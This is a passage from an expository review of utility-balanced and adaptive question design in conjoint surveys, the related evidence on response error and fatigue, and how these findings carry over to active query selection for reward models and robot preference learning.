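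It can do harm. Suppose a designer believes that a logo and a handle are worth the same to buyers of laptop bags, and asks twice about a bag with only a logo against a bag with only a handle. The feature difference is $(1, -1)$ both times, and the information matrix is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & -2 \\ -2 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

Its determinant is zero. Respondents could answer this question a million times without revealing whether each feature is worth 10 points or 50. Replace one of the two questions with a bag that has both features against a plain bag, and the matrix becomes

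$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The determinant is now 4, and the researcher can estimate both partworths. Perfect balance always prevents this, because every question then satisfies $w \cdot z = 0$. ACA's questions are only approximately balanced, so they lose only part of the information. In Hauser and Toubia's simulations, the loss was 26.5% compared with a fixed "orthogonal" design, which varies the features independently.

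Perfectly balanced choice questions leave the same combination of partworths unmeasured, but a lopsided choice question that measures it gives less information. If the logo and the handle have partworths of 1, the question about both features has a gap of 2, and $p(1-p)$ falls from 0.25 to 0.105. If people are twice as consistent, the gap is effectively 4 and the factor falls to 0.018. Measuring this combination therefore takes more questions as answers become more consistent.

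Hauser and Toubia prove more generally that the most efficient choice question becomes more balanced as answers become more accurate. The effect can be large. Suppose two products already differ on several features whose utilities cancel out, with squared differences that add up to 1, and the designer can set one more feature with a partworth of 1. By the measure used in the proof, the most efficient utility gap is about 2.1, at which 89% of people choose the better product. If people were twice as consistent, the most efficient gap would be zero.

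However, the proof adds up the information about each partworth, and that total can be high even when the questions give no information about some combination of partworths. The proof is a reason to match a question's options more closely in utility when people answer reliably, but it doesn't justify making them equal in every question.

### The winner's curse

ACA also adapts to each respondent, which creates a bias that a fixed set of balanced questions would not have. Hauser and Toubia explain this bias using a product with two features.

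Suppose a handle is truly worth 12 points to a buyer and a logo is worth 10. The first question compares a bag with only the handle to a bag with only the logo. The correct answer is that the handle is 2 points better, but suppose the buyer's answer is off by 6 points, up or down with equal probability. ACA then asks the next most balanced question, which compares a plain bag to a bag with whichever feature now seems less valuable. For simplicity, assume the buyer answers this one correctly.

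| First answer | Feature in the next question | Estimate for handle | Estimate for logo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handle better by 8 | Logo | 18 | 10 |
| Logo better by 4 | Handle | 12 | 16 |
| Average | | 15 | 13 |

Both averages are 3 points too high, although the buyer's errors average zero. The error in the first answer determines which feature ACA measures next, and it also remains in the estimate for the other feature, which ACA gets by adding the first answer's gap. As a result, ACA overestimates whichever feature the error favors. If the designer had decided in advance to ask about the logo second, the estimates for the handle would have been 18 and 6, which average to the correct 12.

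The same 3 points are 25% of the handle's value and 30% of the logo's, so the less valuable feature suffers more in proportion.

With more features, the mechanism resembles the winner's curse. In an auction for an oil field, the winner is the highest bidder, who probably overestimated the field's value. Similarly, ACA picks the pair with the smallest estimated gap from a large pool, and it has probably underestimated that gap. The respondent then reports a larger gap than ACA predicted, and ACA corrects its estimate upward.

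Hauser and Toubia simulated 1,000 identical respondents who valued ten features at 10, 20 and so on up to 100 points, and who each answered 20 questions with unbiased noise. The smallest partworth was estimated 18% too high and the largest 12% too high. Willingness to pay is a ratio, so inflating all the partworths equally would not have changed it. But price was one of the smaller partworths and was inflated more than most, which made willingness to pay look too low. A protective boot worth $150 to buyers was estimated at $142, so a firm that could make it for $145 would have wrongly dropped it.

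To check that the winner's curse was the cause, they varied how questions were chosen and answers generated in a simulation with partworths between 0 and 100. ACA overestimated the partworths by 4.2 points on average. When the program chose at random from the same candidate questions instead of taking the most balanced one, the bias fell to 0.1. It also disappeared when they allowed only pairs with equally many features on each side, where a larger answer than expected doesn't push up the total. Keeping ACA's questions but drawing new random errors for the answers removed the bias as well. This last test is the strongest evidence, because the questions were just as balanced and only their link to the errors was removed. The bias grew over roughly the first 20 questions and then levelled off, so asking a few more questions would not have eliminated it.

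### The laptop bags

The evidence from real people is less clear. In the laptop-bag survey, 88 randomly assigned respondents answered fixed orthogonal questions and 80 answered questions selected by ACA. After 16 questions, the partworths were 42% larger on average in the ACA group. Respondents would apparently pay $16 for a handle in the fixed group and $28 in the ACA group, so a firm planning to charge $20 for a handle would conclude from the first estimate that the price was too high and from the second that customers would pay it.

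The winner's curse can't account for most of that. It inflated partworths by 10–20% in the simulations, while the estimated value of a larger bag was $4 in one group and $19 in the other. Nobody knows the true values, the two groups were different people, and small samples explain some of the difference. Green and colleagues had earlier hypothesized that people like to use the whole of a rating scale, so they stretch their answers when every pair is close. This could explain more of the difference. It predicts that small partworths are distorted most, and the data showed that pattern, but it wasn't statistically significant.

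Response error was higher with balanced pairs, and the 16% difference was significant at the 1% level. This counts against the idea that difficult pairs bring a compensating benefit by making people think harder and answer more carefully. Hauser and Toubia conclude only that balance gave no sign of reducing error, which seems right for a study of 168 people and one product. They also note that the winner's curse and the lost efficiency were each about as large as ordinary response error, so these problems would change only business decisions that depend on fairly exact partworths.

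### Pooling doesn't remove the bias

Combining respondents makes one person's unlucky errors matter less, but it does not remove the bias from adaptive balance, which affects the population average too, even when people make no errors. Market researchers often combine respondents with hierarchical Bayes, which estimates each person's partworths and pulls them towards that average.

Suppose the logo and the handle are each worth 50 points on average, with individual values spread evenly between 20 and 80. Each person first compares the two features, and ACA then asks directly about the one they value less. So only people who prefer the handle answer a direct question about the logo, and their answers average 40.

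*The Impact of Utility Balance and Endogeneity in Conjoint Analysis Technical Appendix* reports a larger simulation. The true partworths averaged 54.6, but a single regression on everyone's answers estimated 32.2, which is 41% too low. The shortfall disappeared when Hauser and Toubia put the same questions to new people with different preferences, but it remained when they kept the people and replaced only the random errors. Hierarchical Bayes estimates of the population averages were also too low in a similar simulation.

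In the laptop-bag data, the direction of the difference between groups depends on the estimation method. The ACA group's partworths were 42% higher than the fixed group's when estimated person by person, but 53% lower when the same 80 people's answers were pooled in one regression.

*Investigating Endogeneity Bias in Marketing* argues that none of this needs correcting. Its argument starts from the likelihood function, which gives the probability of the recorded answers for every possible set of partworths. Because ACA picks each question from the answers already recorded, the picking rule adds nothing to the likelihood that depends on the partworths. An analyst who relies on the likelihood alone can therefore ignore the rule.

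Both sides can be right, because they use different standards. Hauser and Toubia ask what would happen on average if a person with fixed partworths took the survey many times. A Bayesian asks what to believe after one survey, given what seemed plausible beforehand. For example, someone who thought that handles are rarely worth more than 15 points would discount an estimate of 18. The Bayesian argument holds only if the analysis includes every answer that influenced the questions and uses a reasonable model of how people differ. According to the appendix, in the simulations with ten fixed partworths and in those on pooling, ACA used the initial feature ratings to choose questions, but the estimation left them out. So some of the reported bias could come from discarding data, which an analyst can avoid.

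### Asking where the uncertainty is

Toubia and colleagues developed a method that adapts each question to earlier answers without balancing the options' utility. Each answer rules out some possible values of the partworths. The values that remain form a polyhedron with one dimension for each partworth. If the polyhedron is long and thin, the researcher knows some combinations of partworths well and others badly. Toubia and colleagues therefore choose the question that cuts across the longest axis, where the uncertainty is greatest. For metric questions, this also produces orthogonal questions, a property that ACA's balance tends to destroy.

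Hauser and Toubia cite a bias of at most 1% for this method, compared with 6.6% for ACA. *Application and Test of Web-based Adaptive Polyhedral Conjoint Analysis* reports a test in which real respondents picked from sets of five laptop bags. Answers to polyhedral questions predicted those picks more accurately than answers to ACA or fixed questions, and combining parts of the three methods afterwards improved accuracy further. Orme and King tested a mix of one third polyhedral and two thirds ACA questions and found no significant difference from ACA alone, though a difference would be hard to detect with so small a share of polyhedral questions.

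So for metric questions, the rule based on the learner's uncertainty works better than the one based on the estimated gap. Zhao and Jun draw a similar distinction between the width of a confidence interval and its distance from zero.

A polyhedral method for choice questions did not show the relative bias that ACA produced, and it was 3% more efficient than fixed questions in Hauser and Toubia's calculations. In earlier simulations it gave more accurate partworths than the alternatives under most conditions, but it did not improve accuracy when response error was high. This fits the proof about accuracy. Adapting choice questions closely to a person helps when that person's answers are reliable.

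### Balanced choices on real respondents

The best test of a survey design is how well it predicts choices that the researcher set aside. Arora and Huber (2001), in *Improving Parameter Estimates and Model Prediction by Aggregate Customization in Choice Experiments*, used prior estimates to build one survey suited to the average respondent. Because everyone gets the same questions, no one's errors influence which questions that person sees, which rules out the winner's curse. Two simulation studies supported the method, and in a field study it produced better estimates of individual partworths and more accurate predictions of individuals' choices. This is good evidence for using prior information, but weaker evidence for matching options in utility, because that was only one of the things the design improved.

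Jon Pinnell of MarketVision Research came closer to isolating the effect of balance in a paper in Sawtooth Software's proceedings. He took four surveys with randomly generated questions and split the questions by balance, meaning how close the top two options were in estimated choice probability. He then fitted one model to the more balanced questions and another to the less balanced ones, and predicted held-out choices with each.

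| Survey | Options per question | Correct, balanced questions | Correct, less balanced questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal computers | 3 | 51.8% | 50.6% |
| Second experiment | 7 | 61.2% | 59.2% |
| First commercial study | 9 | 15.6% | 13.9% |
| Second commercial study | 4 | 75.3% | 72.8% |

Balance produced a small improvement in all four comparisons, of between 1.2 and 2.5 percentage points, and two of the differences were statistically significant. In the computer survey, the held-out question was the most lopsided of the eight, which should have favoured the model fitted to less balanced questions.

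Most of the advantage disappeared when Pinnell estimated each person's partworths with hierarchical Bayes. The gap between balanced and less balanced questions shrank to 0.2 and 0.5 points in the two experiments, while switching methods added 8 points in the first experiment and 18 or more in the second.

Pinnell also tried balancing the options deliberately. For half the respondents in another commercial survey, the software generated four random questions at a time and asked the one most balanced by that person's own feature ratings. The average difference between the top two choice probabilities fell from 0.55 to 0.33. With pooled estimates, correct predictions rose from 71.5% to 72.3%, a difference well within chance. With individual estimates, 66.6% of predictions were correct for the balanced group and 69.6% for the other. Pinnell could not explain why individual estimation did worse.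 Each person had answered only ten questions about products with 39 attribute levels, so the individual estimates may have been poor.

*Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint* (Johnson, Huber and Bacon, 2003) reports the most direct experiment. About 1,000 allergy sufferers chose from sets of three antihistamines described by nine attributes. One group of about 200 got standard questions. Another got questions that an algorithm had tailored to each person's initial ratings for statistical efficiency. Two more groups got the tailored questions after the software had increased their utility balance by swapping the levels of one or two attributes between options. The researchers used 12 of each respondent's answers for estimation and held out the other 8.

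| Questions | Spread in utility | Held-out choices predicted | Error in predicted market shares (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.00 | 75% | 3.2 |
| Tailored | 0.81 | 74% | 2.6 |
| Tailored, one swap | 0.32 | 73% | 5.2 |
| Tailored, two swaps | 0.17 | 69% | 7.1 |

The spread is the difference in utility between the best and worst options in a question, relative to the standard survey. Tailoring alone lowered the error in market shares from 3.2 to 2.6 points, but each added swap made both kinds of prediction worse. With two swaps, the share error was more than twice that of the standard questions. Johnson and colleagues had no significance test for the share errors, and the differences in individual predictions were not significant, so the table shows a tendency rather than a precise effect.

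They explain that the software used each person's ranking of the attribute levels, for example that 15-minute relief beats 60-minute relief, to balance the questions. The answers therefore contained little information about that ranking. Similarly, if a basketball league always matched teams by average height, the games would be close and spectators would learn a lot about the players' skill, but they couldn't tell from the results how much height matters. The correlation between the initial ratings and the final partworths fell from 0.61 with standard questions to 0.36 with two swaps.

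If this is right, restoring the ranking should repair the damage, and it largely did. When Johnson and colleagues repeated the estimation and forced each person's partworths to follow that person's stated order of levels, the group with two swaps rose from 69% to 79% correct, now the highest of the four, and its share error fell from 7.1 to 3.1 points. The tailored questions without swaps still had the lowest share error, at 1.7 points. The recovery also suggests that people hadn't answered the balanced questions carelessly, since 79% correct would be hard to reach from nearly random answers. Some extra error is still possible, and Johnson and colleagues list it as a possible limitation of the method.

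For the same reason, exact ties can't be used to estimate the overall size of the weights, so an analyst who balances questions using outside information must also use that information when fitting the model. Pinnell's pooled models probably avoided this problem because his balanced questions were less closely matched and came from random designs, which still contained many one-sided comparisons.

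Sawtooth's own researchers eventually lost confidence in the approach. *A New Approach to Adaptive CBC* (Johnson and Orme, 2007) describes three attempts to make choice surveys more efficient by adapting them, "without consistent success". One was a laptop survey that no longer aimed for balance. Its tailored questions were twice as efficient as standard ones assuming the initial estimates of people's partworths were correct, but 9% more efficient when judged by the final estimates.

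Johnson and Orme suspect that many respondents screen products on a few features, whereas the calculations assume that people add up the value of every feature. In one survey with nine attributes, they could explain 85% of respondents' choices by assuming that each person looked at no more than four attribute levels. Someone who rejects every laptop over $2,000 doesn't see a $2,200 model with a better screen as nearly tied with one under $2,000, whatever their partworths add up to.

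They are cautious about this evidence because a rule with only two attribute levels could also account for artificial answers they generated by adding up partworths. Still, the possibility that respondents use such rules weakens every test in this section that relies on held-out choices. A respondent who screens on price in the estimation questions can do the same in the held-out ones, and the model will predict well without having measured what the person wants.

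### From surveys to reward models

Active selection for reward models can suffer from the winner's curse because it uses noisy estimates to choose queries from a large pool of pairs. Suppose the true quality gaps in a pool have a standard deviation of 1, and the errors in the model's estimates do too. Among pairs that the model scores as exact ties, the typical gap is about 0.6, and annotators would prefer the better response around 64% of the time. A developer who counts predicted ties will therefore overestimate the number of real ones. This partly helps learning, because pairs with a clear winner that the model failed to predict are worth labelling.

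The basketball problem may matter more. A developer might use last year's reward model to find pairs that it scores equally, collect labels on those pairs, and train a new model from scratch on the new labels alone. If last year's model had learned that accuracy matters, the more accurate response in a selected pair would usually be worse in some other way, and the new model would see few examples in which the more accurate response is clearly better. The survey result suggests an easy precaution: keep the old comparisons in the training data or start from the old model. Keeping the old comparisons also meets the condition in the likelihood argument, because the fit then includes all the answers that influenced the selection.

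The bias across respondents carries over only if the developer tailors pairs to each annotator. It can't arise in this form when every annotator gets the same queue, because annotators' tastes then don't affect which questions they answer.

Other parts of the survey evidence depend on conditions that reward learning lacks. ACA estimates about ten partworths from one person's 20 answers, so one large error can redirect the rest of the interview. A reward model is trained on thousands of pooled labels, so a single wrong one hardly changes which pairs come next. Survey designers can also turn a lopsided question into an informative tie by swapping two prices, whereas a developer can't swap the accuracy of two finished responses and has to search for ties among those a language model has written.

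## Survey experiments: errors, effort and fatigue when options are close

Huber helped introduce utility balance in 1996. In Sawtooth Software's 2012 conference proceedings, he recalls that balancing questions by swapping attribute levels made a survey 20% more efficient with simulated respondents, but didn't appreciably improve predictions of real people's held-out choices. He attributes this to people making larger errors on balanced questions, which are harder to answer.

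His explanation doesn't fit the antihistamine survey very well. The survey used the same kind of swaps, but its most balanced questions gave the best individual predictions once the analysts restored each person's ranking of the levels.

"Harder questions cause errors" can also mean several things. A person may waver on a single question, stop weighing the features and judge on price alone, tire as the survey goes on, improve with practice, or quit. Closeness in quality matters much more for some of these than for others.

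### How researchers estimate error

Researchers can't observe response error directly, so they infer it from a choice model's estimates. Because the model estimates each feature's weight multiplied by the respondents' consistency, a drop in consistency shrinks all the estimates by the same proportion. Suppose the estimates for fare and travel time are 2 and 1 in one set of questions, and 1 and 0.5 in another. The trade-off between them hasn't changed, so the natural conclusion is that people were half as consistent in the second set, with errors that had twice the standard deviation and four times the variance.

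Differences between people can produce a similar pattern. For example, suppose 70 of 100 bus passengers care only about the fare and the other 30 only about the travel time. Anyone who sees no difference on the feature they care about picks at random.

| Question | Passengers who choose A | Implied gap |
|---|---|---|
| A is cheaper, travel times are equal | 85 | 1.73 |
| A is faster, fares are equal | 65 | 0.62 |
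| A is cheaper, B is faster | 70 | 0.85 |

The third question, which posed a trade-off, is the only one on which nobody picked at random. A model with a single set of weights nevertheless makes error seem to have risen by about a third on that question. From the first two questions, the model predicts a gap of about 1.1 on the third, but the observed gap is only three quarters of that.

Randomly assigning people to different questions keeps the mix of tastes the same in every group. Random assignment wouldn't fix this example, because the same 100 people answered all three questions. The model also has to allow each person their own weights, which many older studies didn't do.

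### Error and the quality gap

People feel less sure of their choices when options are close. *Tough and easy choices* (2011) analyses two surveys on the value of nature in which respondents reported how certain they were of each choice. Their certainty rose with the difference in utility between the chosen option and the best alternative. But someone who recognises that two options are nearly equal should feel unsure, and can still choose as consistently as the Bradley-Terry model assumes. The case against near ties depends on people making more errors than the model predicts. For example, at a utility gap of 0.2, the model gives the better option a 55% chance of being chosen, and extra error would move that chance towards 50%.

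In *Choice Environment, Market Complexity and Consumer Behavior*, Swait and Adamowicz (1999) looked for such extra error in ten data sets. Four recorded real choices, such as yogurt purchases and how people travelled to work in São Paulo. The other six came from surveys about subjects including apartments, moose hunting and orange juice. The data sets ranged from 567 to 13,955 choices.

Their measure of closeness is entropy, which they calculate from the probability $p_j$ that a person chooses each option:

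$$H = -\sum_j p_j \ln p_j$$

Entropy is zero when one option is certain to win and highest when all are equally likely. For two options it peaks at 0.69, and the peak rises as options are added. Swait and Adamowicz then let consistency $\mu$ depend on entropy:

$$\mu = \exp(\theta_1 H + \theta_2 H^2)$$

The squared term allows error to rise at first and then fall as the options converge.

Entropy had a statistically significant effect on error in eight of the ten data sets. In four of those, error was greatest at intermediate levels of entropy, and in the other four it fell steadily as entropy rose. So error never peaked among the closest options. Health researchers nevertheless cite this work, along with DeShazo and Fermo's *Designing Choice Sets for Stated Preference Methods* (2002), as evidence that complex tasks make answers less consistent. In these data, that is true in only four of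 the eight data sets, and only over part of the range of entropy.

The estimated effect was large in the orange juice survey. According to the fitted equation, error was greatest when the favourite of four juices would be chosen about 86% of the time, assuming the other three are equally popular. When the favourite would be chosen about half the time, the standard deviation of the error was less than a quarter of its maximum.

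Swait and Adamowicz suggest that this pattern may arise because people try harder on difficult choices, or because errors shrink when the options really are similar. They also acknowledge that differences in taste could account for some of it, since their model gives everyone the same weights.

Random slips could also produce this pattern. If 10% of answers are flipped, a model that ignores slips would underestimate people's consistency by half at a gap of 4, but by only a fifth at a gap of 0.2. Answers at the widest gaps would then look the noisiest even if people took the same care over every question. These results are therefore weak evidence that people answer near ties especially well, but they don't support the claim that error keeps rising as the gap shrinks to zero.

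### Many differences or a small gap

The 44 experiments in *Designing Discrete Choice Experiments* (Louviere, Islam and colleagues, 2008) seem to support the opposite conclusion, because more efficient designs drew noisier answers. The experiments covered two product categories and varied the number of attributes and the differences in their levels. The pattern held whatever the number of attributes, and it remained significant when the model allowed for differences in taste.

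However, "efficient" has two meanings in this field. Scarpa and Rose (2008), in *Design efficiency for non-market valuation with choice modelling*, distinguish designers who use prior estimates of the weights from those who assume nothing about the weights and maximise the differences between the options' attribute levels. They put Street and Burgess, two of Louviere's co-authors, in the second group. So a more efficient question in those 44 experiments was probably one whose options differed in more ways, and not necessarily one that was closer to a tie.

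A randomised experiment shows how much the number of differences matters. In *Attribute level overlap (and color coding) can reduce task complexity*, Jonker, Donkers and colleagues (2018) asked 3,320 Dutch adults to choose between two states of health, 21 times each, across five versions of the survey. Five features described each state: mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain and anxiety. In the versions with "overlap", three features were the same in both states, leaving two to compare. Some versions also used colour, either to highlight the features that differed or to show severity in shades of purple.

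| Version | Relative consistency | Dropout during the choice questions |
|---|---|---|
| No overlap, no colour | 0.75 | 13.7% |
| No overlap, shades of purple | 0.76 | 9.8% |
| Overlap, no colour | 1.00 | 9.6% |
| Overlap, differences highlighted | 1.23 | 8.2% |
| Overlap, shades of purple | 1.25 | 7.3% |

Overlap alone raised consistency by 33%, and overlap with colour raised it by about 65%. The model gave each person their own weights, so this result avoids the problem in the bus example better than most. The estimates leave out people who quit during the choice questions. More people quit the plain version, and if they were less consistent than those who stayed, the true benefit of overlap is somewhat larger than the table shows.

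Overlap in features removes trade-offs, but it doesn't in itself widen the quality gap and would tend to narrow it. Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, build a theory on this distinction between trade-offs and quality gaps. In their model, two options are easier to compare when they are more similar feature by feature, and when one comes closer to beating the other on every feature. A comparison can therefore be easy even when the quality gap is small. If two apartments are identical except that one costs $5 less a month, nearly everyone will choose the cheaper one.

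The most informative near ties are between responses whose large differences cancel out. Shubatt and Yang expect people to find these trade-offs the hardest to judge, which is a problem for advocates of near ties. Near-duplicates are easier to judge but uninformative.

The number of features may matter less than how they conflict. *Complexity and Accuracy in Consumer Choice* (2001) covers choices with up to seven options and seven features. Accuracy depended on three kinds of complexity in how the options compare, not on the size of the task. Jonker and colleagues' result is compatible with this, because overlap reduced the number of conflicts while every question still listed all five features.

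### Whether people try harder

If a close question makes people think harder, the extra thought could offset the difficulty. According to Swait and Adamowicz, Bettman and colleagues suggested that harder choices may reveal more about preferences because people put more effort into them. Keller and Staelin proposed that people become more effective as a choice gets more complex, until the complexity overwhelms them.

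Comparing close options carefully may not be worth the effort. In Swait and Adamowicz's model, people have limited mental effort and spend more of it where a better choice brings a larger benefit. The most anyone can gain by choosing correctly is the quality gap between the options, so halving the gap halves the benefit. If Shugan's theory of effort is right, each unit of benefit then takes eight times as much effort. A sensible person would spend little effort on the closest pairs unless they had some other reason to get the answer right.

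Haaijer et al. (2000), in *Response latencies in the analysis of conjoint choice experiments*, let the errors in their model depend on how long people took to choose. This improved the model's fit and its predictions of held-out choices, even when those predictions didn't use response times for the held-out questions. Uggeldahl, Jacobsen and colleagues (2016), in *Choice certainty in Discrete Choice Experiments*, found that response time was a better indicator than eye movements of how certain people said they were.

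The time someone takes to answer helps predict how noisy their answer is. This doesn't show that thinking longer makes answers to close questions more reliable, since people may be slow because they are unsure. To test that, a researcher would have to change how long people think, perhaps by giving some of them a deadline, and see whether their consistency on close pairs changed.

### Shortcuts

Random error shrinks all the weights together, and a larger sample can make up for it. But if many people take the shortcut of judging a product only by its price, the survey will overstate how much price matters relative to everything else. Recruiting more people like them will make that estimate more precise without correcting the bias.

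When 525 people compared plans for end-of-life care, one set of eight questions used only the top and bottom levels of each feature, which made it highly efficient. Sixty per cent of respondents based all eight answers on a single feature, most often by choosing the cheapest plan. The same people also answered four questions from a less efficient design. On those, a third of the one-feature group, or 20% of the whole sample, made at least one choice that didn't follow their single-feature rule.

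Perhaps these people dropped a shortcut when the questions became easier. But someone who weighs everything and cares a lot about cost could give the same answers, taking the cheapest plan when the difference in cost was at its largest and sometimes paying more for better care when it was smaller. The two-thirds who never broke their rule may have been using a shortcut throughout, or may have wanted the cheapest plan.

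In Sawtooth Software's 2012 proceedings, Huber describes a laptop survey by Keith Chrzan that compared questions in which all seven features varied with questions that varied only a few at a time. By the usual calculation, the simpler questions were half as efficient, so they needed twice as many respondents. Yet their average error in predicting held-out choices was 4%, against 6% for the full questions, even though the held-out choices involved all seven features, which should have favoured the full questions.

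Huber takes this as a case where human error outweighs statistical efficiency. Much of that error may come from shortcuts. He notes that people spend around 45 seconds on their first full question but only about 15 seconds on each one after four or five, and he thinks the later choices depend on two or three features. The simpler questions make people consider the other features.

Overlap does something similar. When both options have the same price, someone who looks at price first has to decide on other grounds. Jonker and colleagues found that people gave extra weight to the first and last features listed, and that overlap spread their attention more evenly. In Sawtooth Software's 2010 proceedings, Chrzan, John Zepp and Joseph White report on two large commercial surveys in which some people decided by rules such as looking at price first. Designs with overlap predicted held-out choices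 better when those choices also had overlap, and predicted fairly well when they didn't.

As with random error, the number of conflicting features seems to matter more here than the size of the quality gap. A person who judges only on price can easily choose between a cheap option and a good one that are nearly tied overall, because the cheap one clearly wins on price.

### Tiredness, practice and dropout

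A long survey could tire people whatever the quality gaps. Jonker and colleagues checked for this by showing the questions in random order, so that later ones were no harder than earlier ones. Consistency didn't decline over the 21 questions in any version. In the two versions without overlap, it started 17–20% below its average and then improved, as if people were learning the task. With overlap, consistency had no such shortfall at the start. A few background questions broke up the sequence after the seventh and fourteenth choices, which may have helped.

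*Tough and easy choices* also found signs of learning, but only in the survey that described the natural area in generic terms. Respondents to that survey became more certain as they went on, perhaps because they were still working out what they thought.

Respondents' answers can become more consistent because they are getting bored. In an eye-tracking study from Sawtooth Software's 2010 conference, Martin Meißner, Sören Scholz and Reinhold Decker found that people paid relatively more attention to brand in the early questions and to price in the later ones. They also looked at slightly fewer features as the survey went on. Someone who has started to consider only price will answer very consistently, and an analyst could mistake this for growing skill.

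Comparisons between surveys suggest a limit below 21 questions. In Sawtooth Software's 2012 proceedings, F. Reed Johnson, Jui-Chen Yang and Ateesha Mohamed analysed 29 health surveys, nearly all with two options per question. They drew thousands of random samples of between 25 and 1,000 people from each survey and measured how much the estimates varied between samples. Going from six to nine questions per person improved precision by 9.3%, but going from nine to twelve reduced it by 5.5%. They estimated that nine or ten questions per person was best.

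That is surprising, since three extra answers from each person should help even if people are getting tired. But the surveys with twelve questions may have differed from those with nine in other ways, such as the disease or the kind of patient. Jonker and colleagues tested fatigue better by following the same people through a randomised sequence, though only in a single survey.

In the Dutch experiment, colour alone cut dropout from 13.7% to 9.8% but left consistency almost unchanged, so people don't leave simply for the same reasons they make errors. More than half of those who left during the choice questions did so within the first three, before they had much time to get tired. The people who left were older on average and slightly less educated than those who stayed. A demanding design can therefore change whose preferences the survey measures, and this won't show in the consistency of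 the remaining answers.

None of this evidence links dropout to the quality gap. The size of the gap may matter more when people can decline a single question. Swait and Adamowicz describe work by Tversky and Shafir in which some people put off choosing, or chose a default, when the options were similar but not identical.

### When a more efficient design stops paying

Suppose a standard survey needs 1,000 respondents, and a design full of near ties would need only 700 if people answered as consistently as before. With near ties, the number of respondents needed rises with the square of the error's standard deviation. If that standard deviation grows by a factor $k$, the two designs break even when

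$$700\,k^2 = 1000, \qquad k = \sqrt{1/0.7} \approx 1.20$$

A rise of 20% in the standard deviation of the error, or 43% in its variance, therefore cancels a 30% saving.

| Rise in the error's standard deviation | Respondents needed with near ties |
|---|---|
| 0% | 700 |
| 10% | 847 |
| 16% | 942 |
| 20% | 1,008 |
| 33% | 1,238 |

The figure in the 16% row comes from the metric questions of the laptop-bag survey. Changes of this size are hard to notice. If 60% of people initially choose the better option in a pair, a 20% rise in random error reduces that to 58%.

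Extra error does less harm to questions with wider gaps. If every question in the efficient design had a gap of 2, error would have to rise by about 50% to cancel the same saving. This is because noise makes the answers to these questions less predictable, which restores some of their information, whereas the answer to an exact tie is already as unpredictable as it can be.

The same arithmetic applies approximately to overlap. In the Dutch experiment, removing overlap raised error by 33%. To make up for that, the questions without overlap would need a statistical advantage large enough to cut the number of respondents needed by 44%. Jonker and colleagues suspect that three shared features out of five was more than ideal, and that an intermediate amount would require the smallest sample.

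A second randomised comparison found a much smaller effect. *Overlap and the Efficiency of Discrete-Choice Experiments* compares two designs with 504 respondents each. The design without overlap was 1.21 times as efficient, so overlap would have had to raise consistency by 10% to make up the difference. The estimated rise was 6%, with a 95% confidence interval from a 5% fall to an 18% rise. The estimate therefore favours the design without overlap, but the interval includes rises above 10%, which would favour overlap.

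Across the 29 health surveys, efficient designs improved precision much less than theory predicts. A 25% improvement in the standard efficiency score raised precision by 2.3%, while 25% more respondents should raise it by about 12%. If extra response error caused the whole shortfall, that error would have grown by about 9%. All the surveys used fairly efficient designs, though, so the comparison can't show what happens with a deliberately balanced one. Each additional feature reduced precision by 5.6%, and adding 100 people to a sample of 250 improved it by about 20%. Reed Johnson, Yang and Mohamed recommend simpler questions and somewhat larger samples.

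*Comparing Designs for Choice Experiments* tested four popular designs that require no prior knowledge of the weights, with 320 people answering 16 questions in each. For the basic choice model, the choice of design made little difference. Differences appeared only as the sample got smaller, when a researcher also has fewer answers from which to tell whether a design has made people less consistent.

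## Robot studies: choosing questions that people can answer

A household robot has to learn from its owner, who may put up with only a few dozen questions, whereas most surveys pool answers from hundreds of people. But the robot's designers have an advantage over developers of language models, because software can generate a movement with a chosen speed, height or distance from an obstacle instead of searching finished examples for one.

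The set-up otherwise resembles a conjoint survey, with movements in place of products. The software keeps many hypotheses about the weights on a movement's features, with a degree of belief in each. After every answer, it multiplies the belief in each hypothesis by the probability of that answer if the hypothesis were true, then rescales the beliefs so that they sum to 1.

### Volume removal

Volume removal was a popular way to choose the next question. It picks the question whose answer is expected to remove the most probability from the robot's beliefs about what a person prefers, before those beliefs are rescaled to total one. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) illustrates it with a robot that picks up plates at a speed between 0 and 10 metres per second. If every speed in that range is equally likely to be the owner's favourite, volume removal leads the robot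 to ask whether the owner prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second. A perfectly accurate answer would rule out half of the range, but people can't see the difference between those two speeds.

The problem goes deeper than this example. Let $\bar p$ be the chance that the person picks A, averaged over all the hypotheses. An answer of A removes a share $1-\bar p$ of the belief, and an answer of B removes $\bar p$, so the expected removal is

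$$\bar p(1-\bar p) + (1-\bar p)\bar p = 2\bar p(1-\bar p)$$

This score is highest, at 0.5, when $\bar p$ is 50%. Two identical movements reach that maximum because every hypothesis gives each of them a 50% chance of being picked. Whichever one the person picks, the update halves the belief in every hypothesis, and the rescaling then restores it, so the robot learns nothing from a question with the best possible score. Bıyık and colleagues prove that the same thing happens with more than two options.

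Earlier robots had still learned from volume removal because the software often failed to find the highest-scoring question. Bıyık and colleagues explain that this search is hard, so the software often chose a question that scored well only compared with similar ones. Such questions could be more informative than the highest-scoring one.

### Information gain

Their alternative is to choose the question with the highest information gain, which is the model's uncertainty about the answer minus the annotator's expected uncertainty:

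$$\text{gain} = H(\text{answer}) - \mathbb{E}_w\big[H(\text{answer} \mid w)\big]$$

$H$ is entropy in bits, so an even split between two answers has an entropy of 1. The first term uses the average prediction $\bar p$. For the second, the software works out how unsure a person with the weights in each hypothesis $w$ would be, then averages the results.

If every hypothesis predicts a 50/50 choice, the model's uncertainty is 1 bit, the annotator's expected uncertainty is also 1 bit, and the gain is 0. If half the hypotheses predict A with 99% confidence and the other half predict B with 99% confidence, the model's uncertainty is still 1 bit, but the annotator's expected uncertainty is 0.08 bits, so the gain is 0.92 bits. Volume removal gives both questions the top score of 0.5.

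| Quality gap under each hypothesis | Chance of choosing A | Model's uncertainty (bits) | Annotator's expected uncertainty (bits) | Gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% under all | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 55% under half, 45% under half | 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 73% under half, 27% under half | 1 | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 88% under half, 12% under half | 1 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| 4.6 | 99% under half, 1% under half | 1 | 0.08 | 0.92 |

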